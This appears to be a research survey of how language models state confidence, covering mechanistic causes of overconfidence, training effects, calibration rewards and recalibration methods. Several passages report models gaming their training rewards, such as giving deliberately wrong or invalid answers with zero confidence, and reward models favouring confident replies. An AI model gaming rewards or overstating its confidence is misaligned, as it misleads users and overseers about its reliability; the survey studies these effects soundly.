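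The researchers then took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Confidence rose for some questions and changed little for others. In a third group, confidence was much lower in the correct answer than in the model's own wrong answer, and the researchers used this group to search for the source of overconfidence.

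The contribution of each connection between components to this drop was estimated by multiplying the change in the signal along the connection by the sensitivity of the high-minus-low measure to that signal. Removing the top 3,000 connections by this estimate, fewer than 0.6% of the total, lowered the measure by 74% to 79%.

In Qwen, the most important components were mostly MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Eight of the top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets. In Llama, several early MLP blocks ranked highly, but ablating them one at a time had no effect. An attention head in layer 14 had the largest individual effect. The components also overlap in what they do. Ablating Qwen's top ten one at a time lowered the measure by a total of about 20.3, while ablating them together lowered it by only 8.5.

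### A preference for the model's own answer

How the researchers selected these cases affects what we can conclude about the components. A model that mistakenly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia should lose confidence when "Canberra" replaces its answer, because the new answer contradicts its belief. In the paper's control tests, replacing the answer lowered confidence whether the new answer was true or false. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in the answer the model chose, even when it is wrong.

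These components respond weakly to correctness but strongly to a change of answer, at least in the selected cases. This differs from a constant push towards 95. The paper describes its findings as consistent with answer-independence, in which replacing the answer hardly changes the report, but they match it only in part.

The researchers also repeated the search on cases where the true answer had raised Qwen's confidence. This search found an entirely different top ten components, more of which were attention heads. So even this small model seems to have some separate components that can raise confidence in a true answer it didn't choose.

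### Better calibration, worse Brier score

The researchers tried to correct the reports by intervening on the top ten components at the reporting position. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average over prompts that contained the true answer. Steering subtracted a fraction of the average difference in output between prompts with the wrong answer and prompts with the true one. Both methods computed their averages from examples in the selected group but were evaluated on all the questions. The table shows results for Llama on PopQA.

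| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Mean ablation has the lowest ECE of the corrections, close to zero. But its Brier score is worse than that of steering at 0.5, which suggests that ablation removed some of the information in the reports.

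The decomposition of the Brier score supports this. The answers are the same in every row, so only reliability and resolution can differ. Reliability, the squared calibration error, can't exceed the ECE or fall below its square. It is therefore at most 0.018 under mean ablation and at least 0.004 under steering at 0.5. Mean ablation's Brier score is 0.015 higher, so even in the case most favourable to it, its resolution is lower by about 0.001. If the calibration errors are similar in size across the bins, the loss is about 0.019. (The decomposition is only approximate when a bin contains different values.)

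Under strong steering, the Brier score also settles near 0.16, as it would if Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly and the intervention made it report a confidence of roughly 20 every time. The paper gives ECE, Brier scores and reliability curves but no AUROC, which would directly test whether the reported confidence still distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

The gains were smaller on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Mean ablation lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.171 to 0.166 and slightly worsened its Brier score. The best Brier score from steering was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from always reporting a confidence of 50.

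The calibration gains are also weaker evidence about the components than they seem, since lowering inflated reports by any means tends to reduce ECE. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts the reported numbers with a formula fitted to questions with known answers, had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four of the paper's comparisons. The researchers don't claim to beat such methods, and present the intervention mainly as evidence about the mechanism. The ablations of individual components are more convincing evidence of that mechanism than the calibration results.

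### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A third study, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), suggests why a model could contain information about its accuracy without reporting it. Miao and Ungar trained two probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence the model would state. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy.

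Each probe picks out a direction in activation space. The researchers compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models encode the knowledge but do not read it out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites this result to explain why stated confidence fails.

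Perpendicular directions are only limited evidence that two quantities are unrelated, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two quantities can also rise and fall together even if separate probes find perpendicular directions for them. Miao and Ungar partly address these problems by comparing sets of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random sets. But when they computed directions from differences between averages, the similarity reached 0.26, so the result depends on the method.

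When the prompt asked for both a confidence report and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The researchers call this reasoning contamination. But their published prompt asks for the confidence first, and they measured activations before the model had written anything. The reasoning hadn't happened yet and can't have disturbed the report, so the effect must come from the different instructions.

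Steering along the confidence direction moved Mistral-7B's average report on mathematics problems between 23 and 99, depending on the strength. Patterns taken from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. Miao and Ungar then chose a strength for each question so that the report would match the accuracy probe's estimate, which lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. This shows that researchers can put the probe's estimate into the report, but not that the model had been trying to report that estimate and failing.

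A probe may also track something other than accuracy. Tran trained one to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then kept it fixed while a user asked the model to answer again. The probe's output rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated its mistake. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model settled on. On new questions, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in Llama-3-8B, and did not hold for the other four models. The result is still a reason not to assume that a probe that predicts correctness detects knowledge of the truth.

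### Whether the accounts conflict

A stored evaluation and an upward push can exist in the same model. Suppose, as a deliberate simplification, that a model computes its report like this:

report = 85 + 10 × evaluation

With an evaluation of 0.9, the model reports 94, and with an evaluation of 0.2, it reports 87. Both numbers are high, but the difference between them comes entirely from the evaluation. Swapping the evaluations of two questions would swap their reports, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. Lowering the constant 85 would improve calibration on hard questions, as steering did in *Wired for Overconfidence*. A crude ablation that fixed the whole sum at its average would also improve calibration, but the model would then report the same number for both questions.

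The components' positions are compatible with this explanation. Gemma's signal reaches the reporting position a little over halfway through the layers, while most of Qwen's important components are in the last third. Late components could therefore inflate an evaluation that the model has already retrieved. However, *Wired for Overconfidence* intervened only at the reporting position, so it can't exclude a bias in the evaluation itself. If models judge an answer more favourably because they chose it, the stored value would already be too high. Researchers could test this by comparing activations at the post-answer token after a model's own wrong answer and after the true one, but neither study did.

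Gemma chose the lowest confidence label when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with averages, which counts against a constant upward push on its confidence. But Llama-3.1-8B stayed confident on trivia questions in Seo and colleagues' padding test. The two tests used different kinds of replacement, but a default of high confidence seems more plausible for Llama than for Gemma.

The studies also examined very different confidence reports. Gemma's labels were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12, and the researchers deliberately included many of its low-confidence answers, which were less common. The 3-billion-parameter models had ECEs of about 0.5 or more on PopQA. Their answers also appeared in the assistant's own message, which raised reported confidence in other experiments.

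Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B. With ten labels and trivia questions, its ECE was 0.06, and it used "Likely" and "Unlikely" often enough for the researchers to build their comparisons from those two labels. With a scale from 0 to 99 and questions from PopQA, its ECE was 0.647. The scale and the questions both differed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But since the same model can give moderate reports in one setting and greatly inflated ones in another, any upward bias must depend on the prompt or the questions as well as on the model's components.

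## What training does to confidence reports

Post-training can bias a model's confidence reports even if nobody intends it to. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident replies to equally good cautious ones, or the reward model behaves as if they did, the score includes a bonus for confidence:

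reward = quality of the answer + b × stated confidence

If b is positive, the highest possible confidence report earns the most reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. A smaller b makes training push reports toward that maximum more slowly, but they still end up there because the formula has no penalty for reporting too much confidence.

### Reward models that prefer high numbers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested existing reward models for this bonus. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each reply in pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When the two replies were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high confidence score.

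The reward models scored even rejected replies higher when they stated high confidence. This is better evidence of a bias than the same preference on good replies, where it is reasonable, though people may have rejected some replies for their length or tone rather than for being wrong. The experiment doesn't show that human raters reward high numbers. Preference data rarely contain stated confidence, so the reward models may have learned this preference from something else, such as assured wording.

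Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On a test of common sense, the models' confidence reports were spread more widely before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

The effect on calibration was less clear. The researchers trained Llama3-8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that PPO worsens calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE), which is lower when calibration is better, fell in nine of these 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, which brought it closer to the model's high confidence. The model's average confidence can be no higher than the sum of its accuracy and ECE. That sum rose in all 12 comparisons, but by at most 2.3 points, so confidence probably rose slightly from an already high level.

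A second version of the training gives stronger evidence. The first version never asked for confidence, so the reward model couldn't score the reported number directly. The second used the same reward model but asked for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Compared with ordinary PPO, Llama's AUROC for direct answers fell from 0.65 to 0.50 on science questions and from 0.58 to 0.51 on common sense. On two other question sets, its ECE and AUROC were exactly what it would get by reporting 10 out of 10 every time. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B.

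### Rewards for correctness alone

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train reasoning models, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages reports of high confidence.

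In practice, reported confidence rose. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and three other question sets before and after this kind of training on mathematics problems. ECE rose in all eight comparisons and AUROC fell in seven. On mathematics, the smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502, so its confidence reports no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. On graduate-level science questions, its ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609, although its accuracy improved slightly.

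One possible reason is that the training algorithm strengthens every part of a successful reply, including the confidence report. If reports of high confidence already accompany right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, the algorithm strengthens them more often.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR without asking for its confidence during training, and it still reported 90% or more for almost every answer. The comparison with the original model is imperfect because the researchers asked for the original model's confidence in the prompt, but got the trained model's by adding a sentence to the end of its reply.

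The paper's abstract states that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. This was true on new question sets, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. But on the training task, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%.

### Damage to token probabilities

Training can also distort token probabilities. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) compared pretrained Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, assistants built from them. It describes the pretrained models as well calibrated and examines how the assistants depart from this. It measures the probabilities of answer letters such as "A", so it doesn't show what happened to stated confidence.

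A common explanation is that training concentrates probability on the answer the model already favours. This can ruin calibration without affecting discrimination, just as the imaginary model D's reports were inflated but separated right answers from wrong ones as well as C's did.

Training can harm stated confidence more or less than it harms token probabilities. In ChatGPT, which had been through preference training, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence to be better calibrated than answer probabilities. In Damani and colleagues' RLVR model, both stated confidence (ECE 0.37) and token probabilities (ECE 0.36) were badly calibrated on the training task. But token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence was at chance, so the model had some information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't convey.

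This advantage did not appear in mathematics, where a similarly trained model had AUROCs of 0.52 for token probabilities and 0.47 for stated confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model usually settles on an answer before writing it out, which makes the final tokens look nearly certain.

### Why a Brier penalty favours the true probability

To give the model a reason to report its confidence accurately, Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

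reward = c − (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore loses the least by reporting the true probability. This is why model A, which always reported 70, had a better Brier score than B, which always reported 95.

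If the model accurately reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0 would avoid the penalty, but the reward would be 0.

Without the reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

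The logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, has a similar weakness even when combined with the reward for correctness. With an accurate report, the expected reward is:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0 when p, the chance that the answer is right, is 0, and negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong. In a small guessing game, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. This option was easy to find because the prompt had offered it. Training with the same reward on realistic questions did not cause this behavior.

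The derivation doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones does best by reporting its average accuracy every time, as with model A. The penalty rewards a model for reporting higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but only an experiment can show whether the model learns to do so.

### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

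Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call RLCR. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had to guess. The test questions kept both paragraphs. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

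| Training | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Six other sets, AUROC | Six other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as the average level of confidence, and this gain in discrimination carried over to new questions. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62%, almost the same as with RLVR. But ECE on the other sets was still high, at 0.21, and confidence in competing answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

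The results also varied with the model and the training data. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised AUROC only to 0.58 in both Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but on the other datasets AUROC reached 0.71 and 0.65, respectively. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics instead, AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other datasets.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

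Training for calibration can also make confidence reports depend less on the answer, as it did in one of the vision-language models described earlier. RLCR's reports did depend on the solution, since they varied more across different solutions to a question than across repeated assessments of one solution. The answer and the reasoning both changed between solutions, so this test can't separate their effects. The RLCR model was trained and tested with the same prompt, so it isn't known whether its gains would hold with a different scale or wording.

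### Estimates before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues propose CALIBER, a method in which the model reports its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of several attempts that succeed. After answering, the model estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this estimate with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers train the first estimate alone for a while, because otherwise it collapses to a handful of values.

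The table shows the second estimate before and after training on mathematics.

| Question set | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
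| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Discrimination improved in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the smaller model on science questions. Training lowered its confidence and ECE fell sharply, but AUROC didn't change, so the model was no better at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always reporting its average accuracy of 38%.

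The mathematics results probably look a little better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report. They didn't do this for the other test sets.

Simplified versions of some other methods gave similar discrimination. For the larger model on mathematics, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.807, slightly higher than CALIBER's, and an ECE of 0.029. However, a version of CoCA that asks for confidence only before the answer had an AUROC of 0.508, so its reports were useless for finding errors even though they were very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.023.

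Finlay and colleagues argue that each estimate needs its own target. When they swapped the two targets, ECE was worse for both models on all three new question sets, but AUROC changed by no more than about 0.03 in either direction. The comparison may not be entirely fair to the swapped version, whose first stage is described as 400 steps long. CALIBER's first stage was also 400 steps for the smaller model, but only 100 for the larger one.

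The argument is also stronger for the second estimate than for the first. Before the model has reasoned, a target of 1 or 0 is noisier than the success rate but favours the same report, because the ones and zeros average to the success rate. After the model has answered, the two targets favour different reports, because the success rate is the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

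Even so, training the final report on the success rate worked well. In the 7B model, a simplified version of a method called COREA that was trained this way had an AUROC of 0.793 on mathematics, compared with 0.753 for RLCR. Much of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may therefore come from judging how hard a question is. CALIBER's revisions also suggest this. On the new question sets, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after a right answer and lowered it by an average of 3.6 after a wrong one, so judging the particular answer made only a modest difference.

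### Using preferences when answers can't be checked

RLCR and CALIBER need questions with known answers. Leng and colleagues instead tried to correct the bias within preference training. Their first method continues training the reward model so that it favours high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The second keeps the reward model and changes the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

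Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for replies that score above the recent average and lowers it for those that score below.

Both methods mostly changed the level of reported confidence. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, both had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six question sets. But the first method had a higher AUROC on only three sets, and the second on four.

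The same idea worked better with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Adding the confidence comparisons raised Mistral-7B's AUROC in all 12 tests, for example from 0.53 to 0.72 on grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning. Part of this gain came from the additional training data, but DPO with the comparisons still beat ordinary DPO on the same data in nine of the 12 tests. The training data were general preference pairs, and the gain carried over to factual and mathematical questions. Preference is an imperfect substitute for correctness, though, and training on a well-written wrong answer can teach the model to be confident when it is wrong.

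### Training a model to say whether it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train models to give a different kind of report. Using a method called ESMA, they ask the model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knows the answer. The model doesn't see its answer when it says "yes" or "no", so its report is a judgement about the question.

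| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, "yes" earns 2p on average and "no" always earns 1. It should therefore say "yes" when p is above 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer followed by "no" earns only 1, which an honest attempt can always match.

The reward depends on two separate conversations, which makes ordinary gradient training difficult. ESMA instead scores many slightly altered copies of the model and moves the model's weights towards the changes that scored best.

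The researchers measure the result with z(H) − z(F), the formula Dai and Wang used, but count a "yes" instead of a high report. The score rose in all five small models they trained, from 0.04–0.64 before training to 0.89–1.02 after. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, but it got 85% of the questions right, so comparing its score with theirs isn't a fair comparison of self-knowledge.

This formula's result can shift with a model's general willingness to say "yes", as it did for the imaginary models B and D. Qwen2.5-3B went from saying "yes" 18% of the time to 51%. AUROC is a useful check. Park and colleagues computed it from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and it rose to about 0.75 in the three Qwen models, from 0.60 in the case of the 3B model. Discrimination therefore improved in the probability of a "yes", not in a stated number.

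Some of the gain carried over to a new format. When the prompt allowed Qwen2.5-3B to reply "I don't know", its choice between answering and abstaining matched its correctness 78% of the time, up from 60%. This figure doesn't fully separate self-knowledge from a general tendency to abstain.

Park and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about fictional events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its score on questions about the fictional events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't relying on how familiar a question looked, since the events had never appeared in its earlier training. But they had taught it only half of the question-and-answer pairs, which could have made those questions look more familiar than the rest.

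### Matching words to the model's own agreement

A model can also learn to report how consistent its answers are instead of how likely they are to be correct. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question and measured what share of the other answers agreed with each one. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%, and fine-tuned the model on the results. This method does not require knowing the correct answers.

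The main measure is 1 if the wording matches the agreement perfectly and 0.5 if the two are unrelated, so a model can't score well just by hedging more often. OLMo2-13B scored 0.52 before training, or 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set.

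The training thus made the model's wording vary with differences between its answers, rather than just making it more cautious. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to describe that answer as certain.

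## Using and correcting biased reports without retraining

A user who can't check every answer might accept the ones a model is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works badly when the model reports only a few confidence values. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether 872 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its reports were 95. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user would have to move to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%.

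That is a lot to give up for a tenth of a percentage point. Based on the percentages, the first threshold kept about 666 answers, 14 of them wrong, so rejecting one more wrong answer would have been enough. But the next group was about 140 answers that all had a confidence of 90, so a threshold had to keep or reject all of them, even though only about 7 were wrong.

One crude workaround is to reject part of the group at random. About 5% of the group was wrong, compared with 2.1% of all the answers kept, so each random rejection slightly improves accuracy on average. Rejecting about 23 of the 140 would bring the expected accuracy to 98%, with about 26% rejected in total. However, this would treat answers with the same confidence differently for no reason, which may be hard to defend in some uses.

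### Accuracy-rejection curves

An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, where the least confident answers are rejected first. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarises how well the confidence reports support this filtering. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the user rejects everything.

If a model reports only a few distinct confidence values, the curve of accuracy against confidence threshold has few measured points, and researchers must choose how to fill the gaps. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, which assumes that accuracy rises gradually between them. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next threshold.

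The choice matters a lot for the four imaginary models, which each got 70% of their answers right. B always reports 95, so its curve has only two points. Its accuracy is 0.70 when no answers are rejected and 1 when all are. The area under a straight line between these points is 0.85, although B's reports contain no information.

| Model | Linear | Stepwise | Ties rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
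| A and B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C and D | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The choice of interpolation had a similar effect on agreement among four samples, which can take only a few values. Averaged over four text classification datasets, its AUARC was 0.808 with linear interpolation, the highest of five methods, and 0.683 with stepwise interpolation, the lowest. Token probabilities, which rarely tie, had an AUARC of 0.723 with either interpolation. Agreement also had the lowest AUROC of the five, at 0.573, so last place is probably a fair result.

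Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which is safer but scores tied reports a little too low. In the last column, breaking C's ties at random raises its area from 0.80 to 0.84 without adding any information.

### Averaging over the digits

Switching to another scale, such as 0–20, has uncertain benefits, so Merdjanovska and colleagues instead use the probabilities behind the printed number. For models that write each digit as a separate token, they compute:

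confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose a model prints 95, and its probabilities were 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 in the tens place, and 0.6 for 5 and 0.4 for 0 in the units place. The tens contribute 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 and the units contribute 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, so the confidence becomes 90. Another answer with a printed 95 but more probability on the 9 would get a higher score, so the two answers would no longer be tied.

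The formula assumes the two digits are independent, but a model chooses the units digit after writing the tens digit. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 apply only after a 9, and commercial services don't return the probabilities for the digit that would have followed an 8. If the model would always have continued the 8 with a 5, the exact average would be 0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 85 = 90.6. The error is small because the tens digit accounts for most of the number's value.

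A confidence of 100 is a bigger problem because the formula handles only two digits. If a model splits its probability evenly between 95 and 100 and prints 95, the formula counts the first digit of 100 as 10 and returns 55. Qwen3-32B never reported 100 on the film reviews, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported it on most questions in Dai and Wang's experiments.

Models that write each whole number as one token avoid both problems. *ConfTuner* (2025) computes a distribution over the tokens from 0 to 100 for training, but a user could average it instead. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) applied this kind of average to ratings of corporate climate disclosures and found that it improved the overall separation between top-rated companies and the rest.

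All these versions need token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that even when the probabilities are visible, they can exceed 0.999 if the model has to reply in a structured format. If the confidence digits have probabilities that high, averaging changes almost nothing. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a service that returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough to cover ten digits but not 101 whole numbers.

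On the film reviews, digit averaging reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers, which is much better than 39.7% but no better than the 26% expected from random rejection. One or two errors could reverse the second comparison. Over the four datasets, the number of distinct values rose from at most 12 to at least 630, and stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC, which random tie-breaking doesn't improve on average, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Much of the gain in AUARC may therefore come from having fewer ties rather than from better information about errors.

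### Recalibration on labelled answers

Recalibration replaces each reported confidence with a number that fits the accuracy observed on questions with known answers. Like steering a model's activations, it can lower inflated reports, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Platt scaling does this with the formula:

adjusted confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here c is the reported confidence from 0 to 1, logit(c) is ln[c/(1 − c)], and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses a and b to fit the labelled answers. With a = 1 and b = −2, for example, reports of 99 and 95 become 93 and 72. (A report of 100 has an infinite logit, so it has to be lowered slightly first.)

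Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from a school science test and TruthfulQA, and Shen used 200 labelled questions from each to fit the correction. The table shows four of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
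|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Gemma3-12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

Correction took Gemma3-1B from extreme overconfidence to near-perfect calibration, but its confidence reports remained almost useless for finding errors. Shen proves that a strictly increasing correction cannot fix this. It keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and the available trade-offs between accuracy and rejection stay the same. Two answers that both had a confidence of 95 also get the same corrected number.

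Temperature scaling, another common method, is Platt scaling without the intercept b. It can't move a report from above 50 to below 50, so it can't correct the reports of a model that always reports more than 50 but is usually wrong. It left Gemma3-1B's ECE on the science questions at 0.262.

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. It often had a slightly lower ECE than Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values into 5.3, and sometimes into one. This leaves even fewer thresholds to choose from. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) also warns that isotonic regression has no safeguard against fitting steps to very few answers.

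A correction can separate answers with the same reported confidence only if it uses more than that number. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* gives an example from a model that assigns a probability to every option. In one group of decisions, the model's median confidence was 0.999. After temperature scaling, which used the probabilities of all the options, the central 80% of confidence values ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. A stated confidence, such as 95, comes without probabilities for the other options unless the user asks for them.

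Recalibration doesn't take much data. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 labelled examples were enough for large improvements, although the corrections were to token probabilities on mathematics questions. But corrections don't carry over well to other tasks. When Shen chose thresholds on the science questions to keep errors below 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

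Guaranteeing an error rate takes more data than estimating one. Shen used the 200 labelled questions to look for thresholds that would keep errors among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none had one for a 10% limit. Two of the three thresholds accepted more than 93% of the answers, so those guarantees were mainly due to the models' high accuracy. The confidence reports helped substantially only for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where the threshold accepted 43.6% of the answers, with an error rate of 14.2% compared with 21.5% overall.

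### Repeated sampling

Without retraining, the remaining option is to collect more information about each answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with Qwen3-32B. Each method's cost is measured relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Digit averaging | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
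| Two candidates with confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

Asking for two candidates gave the best AUROC and ECE for a modest amount of extra compute. Agreement gave little benefit for the compute it used here, but it works better when combined with stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Their combined score is half the agreement plus half the average confidence in the most common answer. If two samples both give "Canberra", with confidence 95 and 90, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.925 = 0.96. If the second sample gives "Sydney" and the tie goes to "Canberra", the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.73.

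| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and related | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

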